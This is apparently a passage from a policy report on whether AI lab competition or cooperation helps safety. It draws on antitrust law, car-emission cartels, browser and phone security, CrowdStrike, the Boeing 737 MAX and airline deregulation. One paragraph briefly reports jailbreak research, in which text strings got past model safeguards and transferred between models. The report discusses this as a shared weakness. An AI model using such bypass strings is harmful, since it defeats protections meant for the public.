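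The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Congress passed the original law in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to organizations that set standards. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying project by the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount.

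However, the act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, so it favors cooperation that does not slow the race to develop AI. A shared laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities could qualify, but a promise by each partner to limit its own training runs probably could not.

The table applies these rules to several forms of cooperation that Felstead describes.

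| Form of cooperation | Main benefit | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Finds faults that one lab's own tests miss | Low, unless labs reveal plans for unreleased products |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | Stops other labs from repeating them | Low, if reports leave out prices and customers |
| Sharing computing power for safety work | Lets smaller labs run expensive tests | Moderate, because it reveals capacity and costs |
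| Setting common safety standards | Raises the minimum for every member | Moderate, if the standard shuts out newcomers |
| Pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold | Gives everyone time to investigate | High, because it delays products |

The number of labs affects the legal risk too. Under their former joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Justice Department and the FTC would normally not challenge a research collaboration if at least three independent efforts with the necessary resources remained outside it. Two labs in an industry with five frontier labs could work together within this limit. Duopolists find cooperation easiest to arrange, but they were furthest from this safe zone because no competitor would remain outside their collaboration. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, which leaves labs in industries with more competitors less certain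 as well.

Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action may keep labs from cooperating even if that fear is unfounded, and notes that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law permits. He proposes clearer guidance from the agencies and new legislation modeled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. A 2015 law set a precedent by exempting companies from antitrust liability when they shared information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would suit sharing vulnerabilities much better than it would suit a joint pause.

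The accord has not settled the legal question. Gan cites an October 2026 warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the signatories' meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A president's participation does not remove those concerns. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that government officials' knowledge and approval did not excuse a scheme by oil companies to raise gasoline prices, because the companies needed permission from Congress.

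Asking the government for a common rule is legally safer for labs than agreeing on one themselves. American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition. If Congress then capped the speed of development, a lab that obeyed would not be taking part in a cartel. But the leading labs might get a rule that suits them without having to defend it in an antitrust court.

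### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. It allows an exception if an agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. An agreement on safety research could meet these conditions more easily than an agreement on a general slowdown, for which companies would have to show that the benefit to consumers outweighed the longer wait for better models.

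A 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but it generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent. Menlo estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 55 and 31 percent of American enterprise spending, so they would be far over the limit if their European shares were similar. They could still cooperate, but they would have to assess for themselves whether the agreement was legal and might have to defend it later.

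The European Commission has also published conditions under which it is unlikely to object to industry standards for goals such as cutting pollution. Any competitor must be able to help set the standard, adoption must be voluntary, and companies that adopt it must be free to exceed it. The Commission had already seen companies agree not to exceed a standard.

### Two agreements that kept cars dirtier

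In the 1950s, smog in Los Angeles put pressure on American carmakers to clean up their engines. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging each other. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install new devices only on dates they all accepted.

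This mattered more because, under a 1960 California law, a type of device became compulsory on new cars only after the state had approved at least two versions, so if no carmaker offered one, the state had nothing to require. The companies told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on the 1966 models. The carmakers then met that deadline with their own technology.

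They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license the patents to others for free.

Under the patent agreement, each carmaker knew that its rivals would get any invention for free, so none could gain much by being first, even though the agreement resembles the cooperation that safety advocates want from AI labs. The alleged agreement on dates would have removed whatever incentive was left. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research budgets fall for the same reason when firms share all their research but plan it separately. Publishing all capability findings slows the labs in the same way in Gan's model. Sharing can weaken competition in whatever the firms share, which helps if they were racing toward something dangerous but does harm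 if they were competing to make it safe.

The European case involved Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, whose diesel cars used a fluid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust. A car that uses more of the fluid can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission found that the companies held regular technical meetings from 2009 to 2014, where they agreed on tank sizes and how far cars could drive between refills, and exchanged sensitive information about how much fluid their cars would use. This assured each company that its rivals would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

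In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets. It told the companies that their work on a standard filler neck for the tanks, quality standards for the fluid and shared dosing software raised no competition concerns.

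### Telling a helpful agreement from a cartel

Engineers from the same companies discussed two technical standards, the filler neck and the tank size. A common filler neck lets any driver use any pump and leaves each carmaker free to build a cleaner car, while an agreed tank size takes away that freedom. For AI labs, a shared format for reporting accidents is like the common filler neck, and an understanding that nobody will test a model for more than four weeks before release is like the agreed tank size.

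A minimum standard can become a maximum if the companies reassure each other that nobody will exceed it. The accord's four layers let any signatory do more than it promised, but companies could use the regular meetings to agree on which safeguards to describe as impractical. A regulator that based its rules on their advice would then be in the position California was in before 1964. Publishing the minutes and inviting outside evaluators would make such an agreement harder. A capable third lab or open-weight developer would also make it harder if it could show that a safeguard works, as outside suppliers did with exhaust controls. A duopoly has fewer such outsiders than a crowded market.

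The legal risk also depends on what information companies exchange. A lab can warn a rival about a vulnerability without saying when it will release its next model or how much testing it plans to do. The German carmakers, by contrast, needed to know each other's plans to trust that nobody would do better. Labs can limit this risk by reporting to an independent body that passes on the warning and keeps the commercial details confidential.

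An agreement on speed is the hardest to classify. Like the carmakers' alleged agreement on dates, it would stop any company from getting ahead. But it would delay a technology that endangers the public, whereas the carmakers delayed one that protected it. Customers would still wait longer for better products, and the labs might earn more in the meantime. A court that followed the engineers' case would consider the harm to competition and refuse to weigh it against a lower chance of catastrophe. Legislators can weigh the two and can require the labs to spend the extra time on safety, which is a good reason to have them set any speed limit.

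A single lab would not need an agreement to do what the carmakers did. It could keep a working safeguard out of its products for years, and the ban on agreements between competitors would not apply because it would have no competitors.

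## What standards wars and software platforms show about safety and security

A standards war occurs when two incompatible technologies compete for the same use. Customers want the one everyone else will have. In *The Art of Standards Wars* (1999), Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian describe three ways such a war can end. The rivals can agree on a common standard, as modem makers did; share the market, as Nintendo and Sony did with game consoles; or fight until one gives up. Shapiro and Varian list seven assets that help a firm win, including patents, an early start, existing customers and strong complementary products. Safety belongs on that list only as part of a firm's reputation. Expectations matter more, because people avoid buying a product they expect to lose the war.

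| Contest | Main rivals | What winning was worth | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct against alternating current, late 1880s to 1892 | Edison, Westinghouse, Thomson-Houston | Equipment sales to whole cities | Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston and sold both systems |
| Betamax against VHS, 1976 to 1988 | Sony and JVC, with partners | Most of the home video market | Sony began making VHS recorders |
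| HD DVD against Blu-ray, 2006 to 2008 | Toshiba and Sony, with partners | Royalties on players and discs | Toshiba withdrew |
| Netscape against Internet Explorer, 1995 to 1999 | Netscape and Microsoft | Control of the main route to the web | AOL bought Netscape, and Microsoft took nearly the whole market |
| iOS against Android, since 2008 | Apple and Google, with phone makers | App fees, phone sales and advertising | Both still thrive |

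### Safety claims as a weapon

Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, which it could deliver only about a mile from a power station. George Westinghouse sold alternating current, whose voltage a transformer can raise for transmission and lower again for the customer. At ten times the voltage, a wire carries the same power with a tenth of the current and loses 1 percent as much energy to heat.

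Edison's side attacked the high voltage as deadly. In 1888 his company published a pamphlet listing deaths from alternating current. Harold Brown, an engineer who had help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with alternating current in public demonstrations, then obtained Westinghouse generators for New York's first electric chair. He also called for a legal limit of 300 volts on alternating current, when Westinghouse's lines ran at about 1,000. At 300 volts, the same wire would have lost about eleven times as much energy to deliver the same power.

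High-voltage wires killed people, including John Feeks, a telegraph lineman who died in the tangle of wires above a Manhattan street in October 1889. The city soon began cutting down unsafe lines, but better insulation and underground cables could also make alternating current safer. In 1897, five years after Edison's company merged with a maker of alternating-current equipment, insurers and engineers helped produce the first National Electrical Code, which set wiring rules for every supplier.

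A competitor's safety warning can therefore be both self-interested and true, so the proposed remedy is a better guide than the motive. Brown's limit would have removed Westinghouse's main commercial advantage, while the wiring code dealt with the hazard. When a leading AI lab proposes a speed limit, regulators could likewise check whether it addresses the hazard or mainly removes a rival's advantage.

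### How partners decided two video wars

The videotape format war shows how quickly a market can tip, though physical safety played no part in it. Sony's Betamax came out in 1975 with one-hour tapes. JVC's VHS followed in 1976 with two-hour tapes, long enough for most films, and JVC recruited many other manufacturers. As more people bought VHS machines, rental shops stocked more VHS films, which led more people to buy the machines. Sony lost but stayed in business because it had many other products.

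Film studios were the most important partners in the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD. On January 4, 2008, Warner Bros. announced that it would release films only on Blu-ray. Large retailers followed, and Toshiba gave up HD DVD on February 19.

Security mattered to the studios, which wanted to prevent copying. Blu-ray offered an extra layer of copy protection, BD+, which 20th Century Fox gave as a reason for supporting the format. A month after Toshiba withdrew, the software company SlySoft released a program that defeated BD+. A promise of security can therefore help decide a contest before anyone knows whether the security works. BD+ was also designed to protect the studios, whose support decided the contest, rather than the people who bought the discs.

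### From Netscape to a browser with no rival

Netscape had about 80 percent of the browser market in early 1996. Microsoft feared that if programs ran inside a browser, it would no longer matter which operating system a computer used. To protect its Windows monopoly as well as win the browser market, Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away and built it into Windows.

Competition made the browsers more secure in some ways and less secure in others. Netscape developed SSL, the encryption that made online shopping practical. In September 1995 two Berkeley students found they could guess the browser's encryption keys in under a minute. Netscape fixed the fault quickly, and the next month it began rewarding outsiders who reported bugs. In 1996 Microsoft added ActiveX, which let a web page run programs with wide access to the user's computer. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, soon demonstrated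 an ActiveX program that could slip a bank transfer into a user's accounting software.

Microsoft released six major versions of Internet Explorer in the six years to August 2001. By then Netscape was no longer a serious threat, and Microsoft did not release another major version for five years. Internet Explorer's market share peaked at about 95 percent.

The slower pace did not make Internet Explorer safe. Microsoft had moved on to other work and left in place risky features it had added during the race, such as ActiveX. In June 2004, criminals used hacked websites to infect visitors who used the browser, and the US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers as one possible defense.

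### Microsoft's security drive and the return of competition

Other Microsoft products had already had serious security failures. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, infected about 359,000 machines running Microsoft's web server in under fourteen hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. About 8,500 people stopped developing Windows for roughly two months to take security training and review old code, at an estimated cost of $100 million. Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000.

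*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) treats Microsoft's new willingness to delay products as an admission of monopoly power, because no other firm could afford to ship late. This supports the theory that a firm with a secure market position can take its time. But Microsoft faced strong competition in web servers, where Apache, a free rival, already ran more than half of all websites. After the Nimda worm, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both Nimda and the earlier Code Red worm to consider replacing Microsoft's web server. Competition in servers gave Microsoft a reason to accept delays that its Windows monopoly allowed it to afford.

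Competition returned to browsers when Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Three months later, Gates announced a new version of Internet Explorer, which came out in 2006 with a warning system for fraudulent websites. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, ran web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a malicious page can do, and installed updates without prompting users. A 2009 study by Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei found that 97 percent of Chrome users had a new version within three weeks, compared with 85 percent for Firefox and 53 percent for Apple's Safari.

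Competition clearly revived browser development and probably made browsers safer, although Microsoft had begun repairing Windows before Firefox appeared. Google and Mozilla could afford to offer free browsers because search advertising paid for them. The market has also become less varied than it looks. Chrome has the largest share, and Microsoft's Edge has used the same underlying code since 2020, so a flaw in that code can affect both browsers.

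### The monoculture argument

A farm that grows one variety of potato can lose its whole crop to one disease. Geer and colleagues saw a similar risk in Windows, which had about 94 percent of the American consumer market in 2002. A backup computer protects against a random breakdown, but not against an attack on a flaw that both machines share. A worm can also use each computer it infects to attack others. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run more than half of the computers in government or any critical industry.

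They also blamed Microsoft for making Windows insecure. The company had tied its programs tightly together so that customers would find them hard to replace, which made the code more complex and its faults harder to find. This part of the argument is less convincing now, since Microsoft improved its security while keeping most of the desktop market. Securosis, a security research firm, noted in 2010 how much the company's products had improved since the debate began.

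The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows the limits of diversity. It infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes, although a patch had been available for six months. At first the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. If half as many computers had had the flaw, a random target would have been vulnerable half as often, so infections would have doubled every 17 seconds. The worm would have infected half as many computers, but in less than twice the time. eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* reports that Scott Charney of Microsoft argued that diversity would require millions of operating systems, not two, because Slammer slowed the internet after infecting a tiny fraction of 1 percent of its computers.

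Diversity also costs money. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith points out that airlines buy few types of aircraft to save on maintenance, even though a design fault could ground the fleet. Schneier helped write the original report but later accepted much of the criticism of it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings and defenses, and that experts can protect one system better than less skilled staff can protect two. He also thought two systems were little better than one.

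Having two suppliers instead of one reduces one kind of risk but increases another. In this example, each supplier has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year, and the two split the customers equally.

| | One supplier | Two suppliers, unrelated flaws | Two suppliers, flaws with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that everything fails | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Chance that at least one supplier fails | 10% | 19% | 14.5% |

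The first row matters most if hospitals depend on AI and can cope when half of them lose it but not when all of them do. The second matters most if one unsafe model is enough to cause a catastrophe. A duopoly can make a total outage less likely while making it more likely that a terrorist finds a model that will help.

AI models share some flaws. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that got past the safeguards of open-weight models, and the same strings sometimes worked on commercial models. They succeeded in 66 percent of tests on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2. A second supplier offers real protection against such an attack only if its safeguards work differently.

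### A large outage without a monopoly

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), its software was designed for 20 input fields but received 21. The software then read memory it should not have, which crashed the computers. Mac and Linux computers did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*.

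Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The damage was disproportionate because many of those machines ran critical services. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike had only 18 percent of its market, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), so a 50 percent cap on market share would not have prevented the outage. An airline that ran CrowdStrike on all its machines got no protection from other companies' use of different security software. Similarly, a hospital that uses AI is better protected by a tested backup from a second lab than by the mere existence of a second lab.

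CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand, and it took until July 29 for about 99 percent of its Windows systems to be back online. The company has since begun sending updates to one group of machines at a time and given customers more control over timing. If it had started with 1 percent of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This precaution works regardless of how many suppliers a market has.

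CrowdStrike reported keeping about 97 percent of its subscription business in the quarter that ended that October. Customers may have stayed because they trusted its repairs, accepted its discounts or found switching too difficult. Even in a competitive market, the company lost little business in the short run after a famous failure.

### Apple and Google as a lasting duopoly

Apple's iOS and Google's Android together run more than 99 percent of the world's smartphones. Microsoft and BlackBerry dropped out, but neither Apple nor Google has been at risk of being forced out for many years. The two companies also share some of the gains. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Google therefore makes money when people buy iPhones, so it has less to gain from beating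 Apple.

Apple and Google have sometimes copied each other's protections. In September 2014 Apple released a version of iOS that encrypted far more of a phone's data by default. Google said within days that new Android phones would also encrypt data by default. It then relaxed the requirement because encryption slowed some phones, and restored it for most new models in late 2015.

Security updates reach Android phones more slowly than iPhones. Apple makes both the phone and the operating system, so it can send a fix directly to every supported iPhone. An Android fix traditionally had to go from Google to the phone maker and often the mobile network. In 2015 Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of Cambridge University found that, on average over the previous four years, about 88 percent of Android devices had at least one of 11 serious known flaws. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do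 Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) describes research by Farhang and colleagues on how competition between Android phone makers, and their changes to the software, can weaken security. Those researchers proposed fines to make the companies invest more in security.

The many competing Android makers did worse on updates than the single maker of iPhones. Buyers could compare prices and cameras in a shop but not how quickly a company would fix a flaw two years later. Google eventually redesigned Android so that Google could update more of the system directly. Once companies began advertising how long they would support their phones, they competed on it. Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 in October 2023, and Samsung matched that for its new flagship phones in January 2024. For phones that entered the EU market from June 2025, makers must keep updates available for at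 least five years after sales of the model end.

Privacy developed differently because it threatened Google's main source of income. Since April 2021 Apple has required apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Google announced a less strict plan for Android that year, then abandoned much of it in 2025. Also in 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million after finding that the way Apple applied its rules burdened other companies' apps more than necessary. A competitor is more likely to adopt a protection that does not conflict with how it makes money, and a dominant platform can use a real protection to weaken other firms.

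Each company also limits choice within its own system. Apple has long required every iPhone browser to use its WebKit engine, the code that displays web pages. *The Time to Fix Web Security Bugs* (Tsai, 2022) quotes Apple's argument that one engine lets it protect all users quickly, whichever browser they choose. Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for browser choice, objects that this leaves iPhone users without an alternative while they wait for a patch, whereas people on most other systems can change browsers. Both arguments are sound. Since 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other engines in the EU.

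Two firms can also cooperate quickly. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a joint system that let phones warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. It kept most information on the phones, and the first version was ready within six weeks. Britain had wanted to collect more data centrally, but its own app detected iPhones poorly, and in June it switched to the companies' design. The duopoly produced a common privacy standard, but it also made a decision that an elected government had wanted to make differently.

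Attackers may be one reason software markets don't always end up with a single winner. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models two platforms, their users and hackers. Better security attracts users, but having more users lets hackers do more damage with each successful attack, which makes the larger platform less attractive to users. So in the model, both platforms can survive despite strong network effects. When one improves its defenses, the other has reason to do the same.

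### Does competition make firms fix flaws faster?

Firms can be compared by how many days they take to release a patch after learning of a security flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws from 2000 to 2003 that each affected several companies' products, for example because the products shared code. They compared patching times as the number of affected companies varied. Companies patched faster when direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets had it.

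*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, gives separate figures for two pressures. Customers' ability to compare rivals sped up patches by 52 days on average, and the risk that another company's patch would reveal the flaw to attackers sped them up by 24 days. Larger sellers also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10 percent more sales, perhaps because one patch protected more customers.

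Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached a different result on the number of rivals. Jo studied 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016, which took an average of 100 days to patch. Firms patched about 5 days sooner when they had one fewer competitor, after controlling for the severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the company and the general trend over time. But this effect was smaller or absent for browsers with more than 40 or 50 percent of the market. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018.

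Jo explains the result with a model of free browsers that compete only on security. If there are *n* equal firms and a share *B* of users never switches, each firm's security is proportional to

√((1 − *B*)(*n* − 1) / *n*²)

In the model, each firm provides the most security in a duopoly where every user can switch browsers. If that level is 100, each firm provides 94 in a market of three and 66 in a market of eight, because the reward for attracting users is divided among more competitors. A monopolist provides none, because everyone in the model needs a browser and has no alternative. If half of the users never switch, each firm in a duopoly provides only 71.

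Jo's data can't test that prediction, because the market always had between four and eight browsers. Internet Explorer also accounts for 441 of the 586 flaws, so the results depend heavily on how Microsoft behaved over ten years. Faster patching might have helped some browsers drive others out, instead of resulting from their departure.

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because they counted competitors differently. Arora and colleagues counted companies that had the same flaw, while Jo counted all browsers with more than 0.5 percent of the market. A company might respond strongly to a rival when customers can compare how the two repair the same flaw, but not to the existence of an eighth small browser. Neither study compares a monopoly with a duopoly across a whole market.

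They do agree that publicity speeds up patching. Jo found that companies patched about 50 days sooner when a flaw became public on schedule. This probably overstates the effect, because researchers often published a flaw once its patch was ready, so a fast patch could cause early publication. Still, the 24-day effect that Arora and colleagues found is in the same direction. A deadline for publishing flaws could push AI labs to fix them in any market structure, although publishing a way around a bioweapons safeguard would be dangerous if other labs' models had the same weakness. AI also makes slow repairs riskier by making flaws easier to find. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 new flaws in Firefox.

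### What changes when the product is an AI model

An AI lab can distribute a fix more easily than most software companies can, because it can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once. Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals in England because many organizations had not installed it. Labs cannot update downloaded copies of an open-weight model themselves.

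Making the repair is harder, though. CrowdStrike's engineers could trace their fault to one extra input field in an update. A model's behavior depends on billions of parameters, and engineers usually can't find a small set of them to correct. A lab can train its model to refuse a dangerous request, but a user may get the same help by rewording the request. The new training can also change other behavior, so the lab has to test the model again.

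Attackers may also choose AI models differently from how they choose software. A thief who wants to steal from as many people as possible will look for flaws in the most popular software. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one capable model, and will prefer the one with the weakest safeguards even if few people use it. The incentives in Arce's model that lead two platforms to strengthen their defenses together are weaker when attackers choose this way.

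Most of the software evidence also concerns faults that firms can fix before all the damage is done. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) finds that in a duopoly, the firm whose product is worth more to customers releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also invests more in patches. Suppose competition leads a firm to release a product with two faults instead of one, but to fix each in 30 days instead of 100. If an unfixed fault costs customers $1 million a day, competition reduces the damage from $100 million to $60 million. If each fault instead has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the first day, competition nearly doubles the risk, and the faster patches come too late to reduce it.

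## What aircraft, airlines, nuclear plants and inspection markets show

Makers of airliners and operators of nuclear plants can't count on fixing a fault once a plane or plant is in service, because the first failure may kill hundreds of people. Their records show how competition affects how careful companies are when early mistakes can be so deadly. Inspection and rating firms are relevant because AI labs have promised to let outside auditors check their safety controls.

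### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus have made most of the world's large airliners since Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Few industries come closer to a stable duopoly. Both companies have years of orders to fill, and neither expects a single successful model to put the other out of business.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing plane with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small plane for the end of the decade rather than put new engines on its 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned in spring 2011 that it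 was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing then chose to put new engines on the 737 after all. One analyst estimated that this would cost $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. American split its order, taking 260 planes from Airbus and 200 from Boeing.

The 737 MAX's new, larger engines made it unstable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

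Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have taken airlines time and money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if regulators required the training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test.

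Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 hours from one part of the testing program. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, told its general manager that the military would stop production over safety problems like those he was seeing. Pierson recalls the manager replying, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

In October 2018, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

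The committee drew on about 600,000 pages of records, but staff from only one party wrote the report. Investigators chose the case because planes had crashed, so it can't show how often rivalry leads to such decisions. Airbus was in the same rivalry and put new engines on its own plane without a comparable disaster.

Boeing also had money to spend on safety. From 2013 to 2019 it spent about $60 billion on dividends and share buybacks, roughly six times the estimated cost of developing a new plane. This fits poorly with the theory that secure profits make a firm careful. Critics cited by the committee blame the McDonnell Douglas merger for shifting Boeing's attention from engineering to its share price. If they are right, a merger that left Boeing with fewer rivals made it less careful.

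### Why flying became safer anyway

The MAX crashes interrupted a long improvement. American airlines had 46 fatal accidents in the 1970s, 30 in the 1990s and nine in a later ten-year period, according to *Airline Safety* by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favors deregulation. So rivalry between two aircraft makers is compatible with a very good safety record. But it can't explain the whole improvement, because accident rates were already falling in the 1950s, when several other companies made airliners.

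Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviews evidence on what keeps aviation safe. Regulation seems to have made commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes, much safer. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, maintenance and equipment. Their deaths per million passengers fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because fewer accidents were due to equipment failure, pilot error and weather. The new rules addressed those causes, so the improvement is less likely to be a coincidence, though other things changed in those years too.

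Customers and investors punish aircraft makers less reliably. After a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the company's shares fell about 10 percent in four days, and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded the model. After another DC-10 crashed in 1989, the shares moved with the market. About a third of passengers booking in the first two weeks avoided the DC-10, but within eight weeks bookings were almost back to normal. Rose suggests that investors in 1979 may have feared the regulator more than the loss of the company's reputation.

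Liability affects airlines mostly through insurance. In one study that Rose reviews, a fatal crash in which the pilot was at fault lowered an airline's market value by between $22 million and $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums accounted for about $10 million of that. These losses give an airline some reason to be careful, but they are small next to the price of a fleet.

Shared accident reports may matter more. Under international rules, investigators try to prevent the next crash rather than assign blame, and the aircraft's manufacturer takes part in the investigation. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers and the FAA also began studying accident data together through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The group says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent over the next decade, though this is its own account and better technology also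 helped.

Nobody has measured exactly how much each of these factors contributed, but the evidence is stronger for regulation than for pressure from passengers. AI labs have no equivalent of the FAA, which can ground an aircraft model, or of an investigator who publishes the cause of every serious accident.

### Airline profits and accidents

Competition could make airlines less safe by reducing their profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accidents in the following year, allowing for differences in flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions in Alaska, and for improvements in safety over time. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was 7.4 percent lower. At the average rate of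 the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The result could be due to good managers being good at both profits and safety. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which suggests that profits themselves affect safety. The main weakness is that the estimates are imprecise, because an airline in the sample had a fatal accident only about once every six years.

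The effect was largest for the smaller airlines, and there was no clear effect for the biggest. Big airlines may find it easier to raise money, or the FAA may watch them more closely. If AI labs behave similarly, a price war would threaten safety most at labs that depend on nervous investors, and least at a lab with a profitable parent company that can support it.

A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. It found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were more likely when an airline was close to its profit goal. Managers near a goal may be tempted to make small cuts to reach it, whereas small cuts wouldn't change whether an airline far above or below its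 goal meets it. For an AI lab, the risky time might then be the last weeks before a promised launch, even if the lab is doing well.

### What happened after deregulation

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 provides a test of how competition alone affects safety. It phased out government control over fares and over which airlines could fly each route, but left safety regulation unchanged (Heritage Foundation, *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety*).

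Rose's review finds that flying kept getting safer after deregulation. Accidents per million departures fell by 54 percent between the ten years before it and the ten years after. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by even more, the opposite of what we would expect if airlines had skimped on maintenance. There is no similar industry that stayed regulated to compare with, so we can't tell whether safety would have improved faster without competition. Accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the earlier trend, but four years are too few to say why.

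New airlines are the main reason for doubt. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about one in 870,000 on new airlines and one in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had passenger deaths, each in a single crash. Studies that counted all accidents instead of deaths found new airlines no worse, and one found them safer.

Competition did not make airlines advertise their safety, either. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that in theory airlines should want to offer different levels of safety to avoid competing only on price. In practice, passengers can't see the difference. Suppose one airline averages a fatal accident every ten years and another averages one every five. In a given year, the first has a 90 percent chance of having no fatal accident and the second has an 82 percent chance, so in most years neither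 will have one. AI customers would have the same trouble comparing labs by their records of catastrophes, which should be even rarer than fatal airline accidents.

### Nuclear plants that had to earn their living

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, while the new owners sold electricity in competitive wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

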